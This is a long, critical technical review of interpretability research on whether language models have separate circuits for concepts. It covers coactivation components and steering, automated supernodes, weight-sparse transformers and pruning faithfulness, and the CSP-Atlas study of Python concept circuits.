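The model originally gave "Beijing" a 97% probability as the capital of China. When the researchers ablated the China component, the model's top answers were other capitals: Madrid (39%), Warsaw and Rome. When they ablated the capital-city component, no answer got more than 12%, and the top three were "the", "China" and "Beijing". For country facts, the researchers chose components partly because ablating them had this kind of effect, which may help explain why the results look so neat.

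Steering is a more independent test. The researchers asked for China's capital in a differently worded prompt, ablated the China component, and amplified the Nigeria component by raising each of its features by a fixed fraction of that feature's highest recorded activation. They counted the steering as successful if the model output "Abuja". They also swapped the relation, for example from capital to currency, and swapped the country and relation together.

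They used three tasks. The first asks for the capital, currency or language of 10 countries. The second asks for translations of 11 English words into Spanish, French or German. The third asks for a synonym, an antonym, the past tense, the capitalised form or the first letter of 8 verbs. Average success rates were as follows:

| Task | Concept | Relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
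| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, the larger Gemma 2 9B did about as well, with 93%, 97% and 92%. (When the researchers swapped countries, 12 of the 270 cases involved two countries that share a currency or language, so the original answer would also have counted as a success.)

Steering between verb relations worked 23% of the time on average, but success depended on the relation. The rate was 81% for the first letter, 31% for the capitalised form, and zero for synonyms, antonyms and the past tense. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle these last three relations. Results also varied by verb, from 83% for "like" to 6% for "possess".

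The success rates depend heavily on how much the researchers amplify a component. For countries, the best setting was 0.1 times the highest activation, and doubling it cut success from 96% to 54%. For translated words, success fell from 75% at 0.05 to 18% at 0.15. Deng and colleagues tried 20 strengths and reported the best one for each task. They apparently chose and tested it on the same prompts, so success rates might be lower on new prompts.

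### Layers, single features and side effects

Concept components start early in the model, with eight of the ten country components and all the word and verb components beginning in the first layer. Most relation components cover only the last quarter to half of the layers, although those for verb changes start earlier. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents concrete things first and abstract relations later.

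We would also expect a component to start early if it responded to the keyword, since features in early layers often correspond to single tokens. (This wouldn't explain why relation components start later, because the prompts name the relation too.) All the prompts name the country, so they can't show whether a component responds to the concept or the word. Prompts that describe China without naming it would help, as would checker prompts such as one about a china teapot. Amplifying the Nigeria component may work much like typing "Nigeria" into the prompt, with the rest of the model supplying the capital as usual.

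For country facts, the researchers also compared steering with each full component to steering with its single most influential feature. Full components succeeded 96% of the time for concepts, 93% for relations and 90% for both, compared with 83%, 83% and 75% for single features. The researchers conclude that the model represents concepts across populations of features. But a component usually spans many layers and a single feature only one, so full components might do better because they intervene on the same signal in more places. I think the high success rate of single features is more striking than the difference.

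The last test measures whether ablating a component harms other tasks. Ablating country-fact components left accuracy at 100% on verbs and on other country facts, and at 93% on translation. Ablating translation components reduced accuracy on other translations to 83% but did not affect the other two tasks. Verb components were much less specific. Ablating them reduced accuracy to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions.

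Some of this damage may be due to size, since several of the verb relations have large components. The paper doesn't compare these components with random groups of the same number of features, the control that Li and Subramani use for circuits.

### Are the components modules?

The strongest evidence for calling these components modules comes from the country prompts. The main China component was identical whether the prompt asked about the capital or the currency, and the language components from the China and Nigeria prompts differed by only a few edges. However, the prompts were nearly identical, with the same three example countries and sentence structure. The researchers then defined each country's component as the part common to all three relations, which removed any remaining variation.

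For translation and verbs, no single component was enough, so the researchers represented each word or relation by combining several components that seemed relevant and had a large effect. For verbs, they also used a different component for each question, because this gave the best steering results. The graph alone hasn't identified a module if researchers have to decide which components belong together.

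The components may also miss part of the concept. When the researchers ablated the component for "fish" and steered towards other words, the model often produced translations of words like "ocean" and "river". For example, steering from "fish" to "here" in Spanish and German produced the word for "sea". Other features evidently still carried information about water.

In another experiment, the same animal had a larger or smaller component depending on the question. The component for a question about its taxonomic class was generally contained in the one for its order, which was contained in the one for its family. Deng and colleagues left this out of their main results because the model often got the answers wrong.

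The feature descriptions didn't make clear what the components represent. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, some components for "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland, and some for translation languages had descriptions about programming. The descriptions may be wrong, since a language model wrote them from example texts, or the features may respond to several unrelated things.

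A set of active features may not behave like a set of concepts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that when researchers changed the meaning of a text in controlled ways, the amount of change in the set of active features didn't match the amount of change in meaning for a human reader. The number of features per category also varies. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), classifiers needed only a small group of features to recognise some parts of speech and a much larger one for others.

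### How much depends on the thresholds

Deng and colleagues fixed the number of features per token at five, the correlation at 0.9 and the corpus frequency at 1%. Their appendices vary the steering strength but not these numbers for SAEs, so we don't know how much different values would change the components.

The limit of five features is strict. In the SAE that Li and colleagues used for the same model, about 41 features were active on an average token, so a similar limit would keep roughly an eighth of them. The frequency limit matters even more for the question of separate circuits, because it removes features that many contexts share, which makes separate components easier to find. The removed features are important, since ablating them made the model's output incoherent. Within a single prompt, components can't overlap, because any two that shared a feature would count as one.

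One experiment hints at what looser settings might do. When the researchers applied their method to transcoders, they used a correlation threshold of 0.7, which worked better, and no frequency limit. The language components were very large and overlapped considerably. After they kept only the features unique to each language, steering succeeded 27% of the time. They think the transcoders' error terms contained some of the missing information. The dictionary changed along with the thresholds, so this experiment doesn't show which caused the overlap.

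*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) relies less on a fixed threshold. It builds a coactivation graph for a driving model with a correlation threshold of 0.35 and finds four groups of 27 to 64 features, which correspond to left turns, right turns, and slow and fast driving straight ahead. A second algorithm, which needs no threshold, puts 94.3% of the features in the same groups. Deng and colleagues could have run this useful check too, although four driving situations are far fewer than the concepts in a language model.

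*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) takes a statistical approach for models trained on gene activity in single cells. For features i and j, it compares how often they are active together with how often this would happen if they were independent:

PMI(i, j) = log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))]

If two features are each active on 1% of positions and both active on 0.08%, they coincide eight times as often as expected, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 8 = 3. The researchers kept an edge between two features only if its PMI was higher than expected from shuffled data (p < 0.001). Their data covered about 4 million positions. In a thirty-token prompt, features active on only one token can't give much evidence of a lasting association.

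### Automated supernodes

Features that are active together (coactivation) may have different roles. The hand-made supernodes in attribution graphs are meant to group features with the same role. A graph for a short factual prompt can contain 600 to 5,000 features, and an experienced person needs about two hours to read it, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). Several groups have therefore tried to automate the process.

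In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give a language model a description of each feature and ask it to group the features. They compared these groups with human ones on 15 graphs from Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the group's member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 67% of the time for human groups, about 81–83% for automated groups of similar size and 22% for random groups. This test favours the automated method, because that method groups features by their descriptions. In a second test, the language model had to recognise texts that activate the group. The score was about 82% for both human and automated groups, and 55% for random ones.

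They also made 100 prompts like the one about the state containing Dallas, in which the model has to identify a state or country before naming its capital. The method found a supernode for that intermediate step in 97 of them. Suppressing it made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made that answer more likely. So these groups affect the output, but they depend on the prompt. In the Dallas example, the instructions allow features for neighbouring states to form one group and features for Texas to form another. A question about a different state would need different groups, even if the model's features were the same.

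In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group units by what they do. They work with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, but the method also applies to dictionary features. For each neuron, they estimate how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. Two neurons count as similar only if both profiles match, so neurons that respond to the same input but push the answer in opposite directions go into different groups.

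On the capitals questions, this produced groups of fairly even size, and almost no pairs of neurons within a group had opposite effects. But the groups weren't clearly separate. The silhouette score compares how close each neuron is to its own group and to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. Scores this close to zero mean that many neurons would fit almost as well in a neighbouring group. The researchers also choose the number of groups themselves. The groups can therefore summarise a graph usefully even if they aren't natural units of the model.

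Probe prompting comes closer to testing for a concept, because it measures how each feature responds when the concept appears in other contexts. It then uses fixed rules to classify the feature as detecting a word, representing a relation or promoting an output. A companion post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, replaced entities in otherwise identical prompts and found that about 64% of the features carried over. The overlap was 80–92% in early layers and 0–50% in late ones. The post covers only a few short prompts and doesn't test paraphrases. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses the same grouping procedure but looks for features whose role changes after a factual edit.

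If supernodes reflect lasting parts of the model, the same features should appear together in many circuits. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses this idea to define "modular feature groups". In circuits for continuing numbered sequences, one group helps recognise an opening bracket and another contains features that detect repeated context. Both functions could be useful for many concepts, so these groups look more like shared components than concept circuits.

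## Does training with sparse weights separate circuits?

Dictionaries and coactivation graphs are ways of finding better units in a model after training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead changed the training so that the model's own units would be easier to tell apart. Their weight-sparse models have too few connections to easily spread one concept over hundreds of neurons. If tasks or concepts ever have separate circuits, models like these are a good place to look for them.

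### How the training works

The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code written by GPT-4 models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

Each training step first adjusts every weight slightly, as usual. It then ranks the weights in each matrix by size, ignoring the sign, and sets all but the largest to zero. If the limit is two weights per matrix and the adjusted values are 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, then 0.2 and 0.1 become zero. The next step adjusts the zeros too, so a weight that was set to zero can return if its adjustment makes it larger than one of the others. The limit usually falls over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models.

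A weight of zero means there is no connection, so the researchers can draw a circuit down to its individual weights. The nodes are neurons, individual attention head channels, and individual residual stream coordinates that a block reads from or writes to. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A circuit in which one neuron reads one coordinate and writes to another therefore has 3 nodes and 2 edges. OpenAI released the models, and the 106 Python concept circuits that Wilam describes come from one of them.

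### Pruning a model down to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 Python tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it has to close a string with the right quotation mark. In another, a variable starts out as either a set or a string, and the model has to predict whether `.add` or `+=` later follows its name.

To find the circuit for a task, they give every node a mask value. If the value is positive, the node works as usual. If not, its activation stays at its average over the training data, for all prompts and all token positions. An algorithm then adjusts the mask values, but not the model's weights, to make this sum small:

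task loss + c × number of nodes kept

A larger c gives a smaller circuit. Switching a node on or off is a jump with no useful slope, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Finally, the researchers looked for the smallest number of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which means the right answer gets a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15) on a typical prompt. They tuned the method's many settings separately for each combination of model and task. The resulting circuits were much smaller than those they got by ranking nodes by estimated effect.

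They then compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts Python equally well. At the same task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average across the tasks. When they ablated only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed. The circuits contain a tiny fraction of the model's nodes, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the collapse.

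### The quote-closing circuit

The cleanest example is the circuit that closes a string, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects the opening quotation mark, and another registers the mark's type. A later attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The head finds the opening mark by combining a key from the first neuron with a query that is a positive constant at the last token.

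The four main components are the two neurons, a query-key channel and a value channel. Together they have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 connect them to nodes outside the circuit, so the circuit is not isolated. Some of these edges may bring in other information, and others may carry the components' output to parts of the model that do other things. The circuit works when everything outside it is held at its average value, so closing the string doesn't require those 32 edges, but this doesn't tell us what they do on other code.

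Still, a person could check all 41 connections. By comparison, a single neuron in a dense model with a residual stream of 2,048 numbers has 4,096 connections to the stream, half incoming and half outgoing. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the 41-connection circuit without knowing the task in advance.

They also looked at how some of the nodes behave across the training data. The attention head's output for one coordinate is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, but they picked this node because its behavior is unusually clean. The query is not perfectly constant, and its variation with context matters a little. Fixing it at one value everywhere raises the loss on the training data by 18% of the increase caused by removing it.

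### Two less isolated circuits

The researchers worked out two more circuits by hand, spending about a day on each of the three. They had chosen all three tasks because they seemed simple, but these two circuits are much more entangled with the rest of the model. The circuit for tracking whether a variable is a set or a string uses seven attention channels with 100 edges. The circuit for closing nested lists uses six channels with 283 edges, plus 59 nodes with another 1,217 edges that the researchers left out of their simplified description. They doubt that anyone could easily trace either circuit without data from the task.

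The nested-list circuit, however, is the best evidence that a pruned circuit can describe the full model. The choice between `]` and `]]` depends on how deeply the current list is nested. One channel responds to every opening bracket, and an attention head averages that channel's value over all the tokens so far. A second head makes `]]` more likely only if the average is high enough.

Averaging is a poor way to count open brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It should also close a flat list with `]]` if an earlier comment contains unmatched opening brackets. Gao and colleagues found both errors, on inputs unlike those they had used to find the circuit. The error with long lists also occurs in the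 unpruned model and even in dense models of similar ability.

### A replication questions the pruning

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work on three English tasks, using models trained on simple stories, and mostly reproduced the main result. On two tasks involving pronouns, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing whether to end a sentence with a question mark or a period, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

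The researcher then checked whether the pruned circuits were faithful, meaning that they reflect what the full model does. In the ordinary pronoun task, the model has to continue a sentence about Leo with "he" and one about Mia with "she". In a nonsense version, the right answers were "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still produced a circuit that gave the right answer about 95% of the time. It had only about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task at a similar loss. The nonsense circuit's larger size is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is very few for a task the model never learned.

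Pruning also changed what some nodes did. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict the sentence type. A pronoun circuit also solved its task differently after pruning. In the full model, its attention head attends from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, the head had no query or key nodes left, so it attended to all tokens equally. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes hardly responded to anything but names.

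The third check used prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him", to match the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed in two ways:

| Names | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Leo, then Mia | him (correct) | him (correct) |
| Leo, then Samuel | him (correct) | her (wrong) |

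The full model was right on 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it can't be relying mainly on the second name. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times, changing only the random starting values of the mask and the order of the data, and 77 runs met the loss target. On same-gender prompts, many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability of almost zero. (All runs used the same tuned settings, which may have been unlucky ones.)

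*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "circuit non-uniqueness" for cases where two different circuits both perform a task almost as well as the full model. In the pronoun runs, the circuits agreed on the prompts used for pruning but disagreed on others, so we could not tell from good performance on the task which one matched the model.

The researcher concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, not that sparse training is a bad idea. The results may also not apply to the OpenAI circuits, because the replication set ablated nodes to zero while Gao and colleagues set them to averages. The researcher chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, however, the circuit for a simple pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes.

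I therefore put more weight on the nested-list circuit than on the 16-fold difference in size, because predictions based on the circuit held in the unpruned model, while the size difference depends on pruning across all 20 tasks. The sparse models may still have smaller circuits under a stricter method, but someone would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

### How to make pruning stricter

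Gao and colleagues acknowledge that setting a node to its average value is an imperfect test of whether it matters. If a node is irrelevant, setting it to any value it takes in the training data, not just the average, should not affect the result. In early experiments, this stricter test was much harder for their circuits to pass.

Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block, caused part of the problem in the replication. Pruning removes many contributions to the stream, which makes it shorter, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains. If a circuit keeps a tenth of the signal for the right answer and the stream also shrinks to a tenth of its length, the next block receives as strong a signal as before. When the researcher fixed the rescaling factors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. On same-gender prompts, this improved the circuits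 from the larger of two models but worsened those from the smaller one.

Another researcher, who works on splitting models' weights into simpler components, suggested a more general remedy, which is to ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of all of them at once. A faithful circuit should work whichever of those nodes are present. Suppose two nodes push the answer in opposite directions with equal strength, so they cancel out. Pruning can keep the helpful node and delete the other, and the circuit then seems to have an ability that the full model lacks. With random ablation, the deleted node will often be present, and the false ability will disappear.

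An adversary could also choose the subsets to do as much damage as possible. The adversary would need restrictions, such as having to use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The researcher who proposed the adversary expects it to make fixing the rescaling factors unnecessary.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) addresses two of the problems differently, using models that classify images. The circuits have to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, so they gain nothing by correcting its mistakes. Zhang also limits how much the normalisation can amplify the remaining nodes, and compares circuits only when they match their models equally well. Without the limit on amplification, circuits in models with 90% of their weights removed looked smaller than they should have.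 In one comparison, changing the order of the training images so that all images of a class came first increased the gap between sparse and dense circuits from 1.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

### Small circuits and separate circuits

With these corrections, Zhang tested whether removing weights from a finished model also gives simpler circuits. For each of 100 image classes, the study extracted the nodes that a vision transformer needs to recognize that class. The circuits in models with 70% and 90% of their weights removed had about a third and a ninth as many weights as those in the dense model. But they had slightly more nodes (15.6–15.9% of the total, compared with 15.0%), and circuits for different classes overlapped no less.

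The 16-fold difference may therefore come partly from how Gao and colleagues measure circuits, which is mainly by counting edges. A circuit in a sparse model could have few edges just because the model has few weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because the replication counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two of its three tasks. Zhang suggests that a model trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around the limit on weights, whereas later pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised. Training the same vision model with sparse weights from the start would test Zhang's explanation.

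Even a circuit with very few nodes may share those nodes with other tasks. Gao and colleagues say that concepts in their sparse models are often still spread over several nodes that also do other things, especially on harder tasks, though much less than in dense models.

Sheng and Fu (2026) test separation more directly in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers with up to 90% of their weights at zero to write proof steps in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Some tasks needed one logical rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. Others combined rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". The circuits for combined tasks contained components that the circuits for single rules didn't. Ablating these extra components in a sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined tasks but left it largely unchanged on the single-rule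 tasks.

So part of the circuitry for combining rules is separate from the circuitry for the rules themselves. Combining rules probably still depends on the circuitry for single rules, since a combined proof uses those rules. The sparsest models in this study kept 10% of their weights, about 100 times the share in the sparsest OpenAI models, so these results may be weak evidence about extreme sparsity.

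### Can people interpret single weights?

If sparse training separates a model's functions, it may be possible to say what individual weights are for. An ICML 2026 workshop paper, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports that this is possible for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones.

The full version, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, explains the method. For each weight, the researchers set it to zero and find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads these places and writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, in the form of Python functions. To test a rule, the researchers remove the weight everywhere and restore it only where the rule applies. The recovery is the share of the lost performance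 that comes back:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

They also restore the weight only where the rule does not apply, which gives a second number, the inverse. The weight's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 − inverse. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the rule was that the current token is `import` or `from`. Recovery was 100% and the inverse was 0%, so the score was 1. A rule with a recovery of 60% and an inverse of 40% would score 0.6, below the required 0.75. Rules that apply to more than half of all tokens don't count.

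The results below are for text that the language model wasn't trained on. The stricter rate counts a weight only if its average score over ten further samples is reliably high.

| Model | Interpretable weights | Stricter rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

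The replication's two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Under the stricter test, the sparse model had about six times the other's share of interpretable weights. The absolute rates are less certain because they changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

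Part of the gap may arise because removing a single weight from a dense model usually changes very little, which gives the language model less information to interpret. In the sparse models, weights with large effects were the most likely to be interpretable.

The rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Most refer to a single token, and few refer to more than two or three neighbouring ones. None could describe a weight that matters anywhere inside an open string, for example. Interpretable weights also don't necessarily form separate circuits. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, each with its own rule. Some of the rules refer to one-digit numbers, others to two-digit or three-digit numbers. The weights have distinct roles, but their signals all go into the same neuron, and any task that involves numbers could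 use it.

### Cost and ordinary models

For a model of a given size, having fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that graphics processors are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little computation. The researchers don't expect to train frontier models this way.

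They still want to use sparse models to understand dense ones, so they train a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model before every attention and MLP block. The training loss rewards both accurate translation and predictions that match the dense model's when one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest.

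In one test, researchers gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's signal for quote type to its value for a single quotation mark. When they translated this change and applied it to the dense model, that model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change to a signal for whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer dense model and a hand-picked node, so they are only early evidence that sparse and dense models can share a representation.

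Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a sparse model at all. They approximate a weight matrix W in an existing model by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit, which reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. The method chooses A and B to make the following error small, with a limit on how many of their entries may be nonzero:

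average of ‖hW − hAB‖²

Here h is an activation vector from sample text, so the approximation is best for inputs the model receives. The method matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1% of their training data. In models with up to 27 billion parameters, its circuits needed fewer connections to perform the test tasks. The researchers replaced only one matrix at a time in the larger models, but in GPT-2 Small they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices and then fine-tuned the nonzero values. They chose units by estimated effect instead of training a mask to minimise the task loss, which probably reduces the risk of the kind of false circuit that the replication found.

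Sparse activations can also produce small circuits without sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. For 14 of 15 test prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to give the model's chosen next word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median was 12. Each circuit explains a single prediction, so it is weaker evidence of separation than a circuit that works for every prompt of a task.

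The neurons were much easier to describe, though. A language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to guess which of 20 new texts would activate the neuron. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicts text equally well and 50% for random guessing. Korznikov and colleagues then trained a smaller, dense MLP block to imitate a sparse one, and each of its neurons combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons.

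## Does a sparse code model have a circuit for every Python construct?

Gao and colleagues started from 20 tasks and looked for the circuit behind each one. In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam started from 106 Python concepts and looked for the units that respond to each. The study reports a circuit for every concept, which seems to be direct evidence that a transformer handles concepts separately. The `break` statement, which ends a loop early, is a simple example of how the method works.

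The model is one of the weight-sparse models from Gao and colleagues. According to OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, the page that comes with the download, Gao and colleagues used it to work out the circuits for nested lists and variable types. It has 0.4 billion weights, and the MLP block in each of its 8 layers has 2,048 output dimensions. Generally only about 512 of these can be active at once. Wilam uses the output dimensions as the units, without a learned dictionary.

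### The prompts

Before Python runs a program, it converts the code into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents the code's structure. A `for` loop becomes a node of type For, and a `break` statement becomes a node of type Break. The list of concepts contains 43 node types and 63 builtins, which are functions, types and errors that Python provides without an import, such as `print`, `list` and `ValueError`.

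Each prompt combines a node type with a builtin. A prompt for Break and `list` might look something like this:

```python
for price in list(prices):
    break
```

A program generates 50 variations for each pair. The variable names come from finance, biology, gaming, physics or online shopping. About 40% of the snippets stand on their own, 30% are inside a function and 30% are inside a class method. Some have unrelated code before or after them. Wilam discards snippets that the model predicts very poorly and ends up with 1,276 pairs and 63,800 prompts. Because the variable names, position and builtin vary, a dimension that is active on all the Break prompts is probably not responding to any of those three.

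### From activations to a circuit for `break`

The circuit for Break comes out of four steps:

1. Run each prompt through the model once and record every layer's MLP output at the last token.
2. Count a dimension as active if its value is further from zero than a threshold, ε.
3. For each pair, such as Break and `list`, keep the dimensions that are active on at least C% of the 50 variations.
4. Keep only the dimensions that survive step 3 for every builtin that appears with Break.

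For a builtin such as `list`, step 4 instead keeps the dimensions that survive for every node type. Wilam reads only the last token because attention can carry information to it from every earlier token.

Step 2 discards some information because it treats −2 the same as 2, and 0.6 the same as 6. Gao and colleagues warn that some features in their models are not simply on or off. For example, the nested-list circuit depends on the size of a value. But that value comes from an attention head, so a study of MLP outputs would miss it even without step 2.

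Every snippet with a `break` statement also contains the word "break", so the circuit might respond only to the word. Checker prompts are a test for this. They contain the word without the statement, in one of five places:

| Place | Example |
|---|---|
| String | `msg = "for break results"` |
| Comment | `x = 42 # break` |
| Variable name | `breakdown_count = 5` |
| Dictionary key | `{"break": True}` |
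| Printed string | `print("break time")` |

Wilam generated about 50 checker prompts for each of the 58 concepts that have a testable keyword (24 node types and 34 builtins). An automatic check confirms that each prompt is valid Python and contains the keyword as a token but not the construct.

Let A be the concept circuit, and B the set of dimensions that are active on at least C% of the checker prompts. The concept-only set, A \ B, consists of the dimensions in A that are not in B. The concept fraction is its share of the circuit:

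concept fraction = |A \ B| / |A|

Here is a made-up example with four dimensions, three builtins and C = 80%. Each number is the share of prompts on which the dimension is active.

| Dimension | Break, `list` | Break, `dict` | Break, `range` | Checker prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 96% | 90% | 88% | 4% | Concept-only |
| Q | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Shared |
| R | 94% | 30% | 92% | 2% | Not in the circuit |
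| S | 10% | 6% | 12% | 86% | "Token-only" |

P and Q make up the circuit for Break. Q is also active on the checker prompts, so the concept-only set is {P} and the concept fraction is 1/2. R drops out because it is often inactive when the builtin is `dict`.

Wilam's name for dimensions like S, "token-only", is misleading. Real `break` statements contain the token too, so a dimension that responded to the token alone would look like Q. S must be responding to something else about the checker prompts, such as the word appearing inside a string. Similarly, P could be responding to something about the Break prompts other than the `break` statement.

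### Results at nine settings

Wilam repeated the procedure with three thresholds and three consistency levels. All 106 concepts had a non-empty circuit at all nine combinations. The average concept fractions were as follows, with node types first and builtins second:

| Threshold ε | C = 20% | C = 50% | C = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% / 0.4% | 3.4% / 1.2% | 8.3% / 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 8.5% / 1.5% | 8.5% / 1.5% | 8.5% / 1.6% |
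| 0.5 | 9.9% / 0.5% | 9.9% / 0.5% | 9.8% / 0.3% |

Node types have the higher fraction at every setting, by a factor of 3 to 33. (The paper's appendix gives a range of 4 to 9, which doesn't match these averages.) But even for node types, on average at least 90% of the circuit is also active on the checker prompts.

The fraction varies a lot by layer. At ε = 0.001 and C = 80%, it was:

| Layer | Modular node types | Non-modular node types | Builtins |
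|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 30.4% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 23.4% | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 17.6% | 6.1% | 2.6% |

The "modular" node types are Import, ImportFrom, Break, Continue, Pass and Assert, which are complete statements with no indented block below them. (This sense of "modular" is unrelated to structural or functional modularity.) The 18 non-modular types are the others with a keyword, such as For, If and FunctionDef. In layer 1, almost everything in the circuits is also active on the checker prompts, but in layer 5 nearly a third of the average modular circuit is not.

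These fractions by layer come from the most favourable consistency level for this threshold. C determines both which dimensions belong to the circuit and which belong to B. Suppose a dimension responds to "break" in strings, variable names and dictionary keys, but not in comments or printed strings, so it is active on about 60% of the checker prompts. At C = 80% it stays out of B and can count as concept-only, although it often responds to the word alone. At C = 20% or 50% it belongs to B. This may partly explain why the average for node types rises from 1.6% at the lowest level to 8.3% at the highest.

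### Ten dimensions for six constructs

The paper's abstract gives a much higher number. It puts the concept-only share of the "loudest-firing neurons" at up to 62.5%. This comes from layer 5 at the strictest setting, ε = 0.5 and C = 80%:

| Group | Concept-only | Shared | Total | Concept fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 modular node types | 10 | 6 | 16 | 62.5% |
| 18 non-modular node types | 32 | 23 | 55 | 58.2% |
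| 34 builtins | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0.0% |

The counts are totals for each group, so the 62.5% is 10 of 16 dimensions for six constructs together. That is an average of fewer than two concept-only dimensions per construct, and Break could have several or none. If two constructs share a dimension, the total presumably counts it twice. If just one of the ten were also active on the checker prompts, the fraction would be 9/16, or 56%, and the modular group would fall below the non-modular one.

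Layer 5 is also far from typical. At the same setting, the average for node types over all eight layers is 9.8%. If layer 5 is at about 60%, the other seven layers average only about 3%.

Still, the table shows a real difference between the node types, which have 42 concept-only dimensions in total, and the builtins, which have none. The keyword alone doesn't reliably activate those 42 dimensions, at least not in the places the checker prompts cover.

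The result for builtins doesn't fit well with the claim of dedicated circuitry for every concept. Every dimension in layer 5 that passes the strict test for one of these builtins is also active when the builtin's name appears in places such as strings and comments. Wilam acknowledges that builtin circuits are almost entirely token-driven. The paper's explanation is that the intersection over node types removes whatever `print` does in any particular construct, leaving mainly the response to its name. That is reasonable, but it means that `print` has a circuit only in a much weaker sense than the claim suggests.

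### One check or nine?

The nine settings amount to a single check of whether the circuits are non-empty, although according to Wilam they show that the circuits do not depend on a permissive threshold. A dimension whose value is above 0.5 is also above 0.1 and 0.001, and one that is active on at least 80% of prompts is also active on at least 50% and 20%. The circuit at the strictest setting is therefore a subset of the circuit at every other setting, so if it isn't empty, none of the others are.

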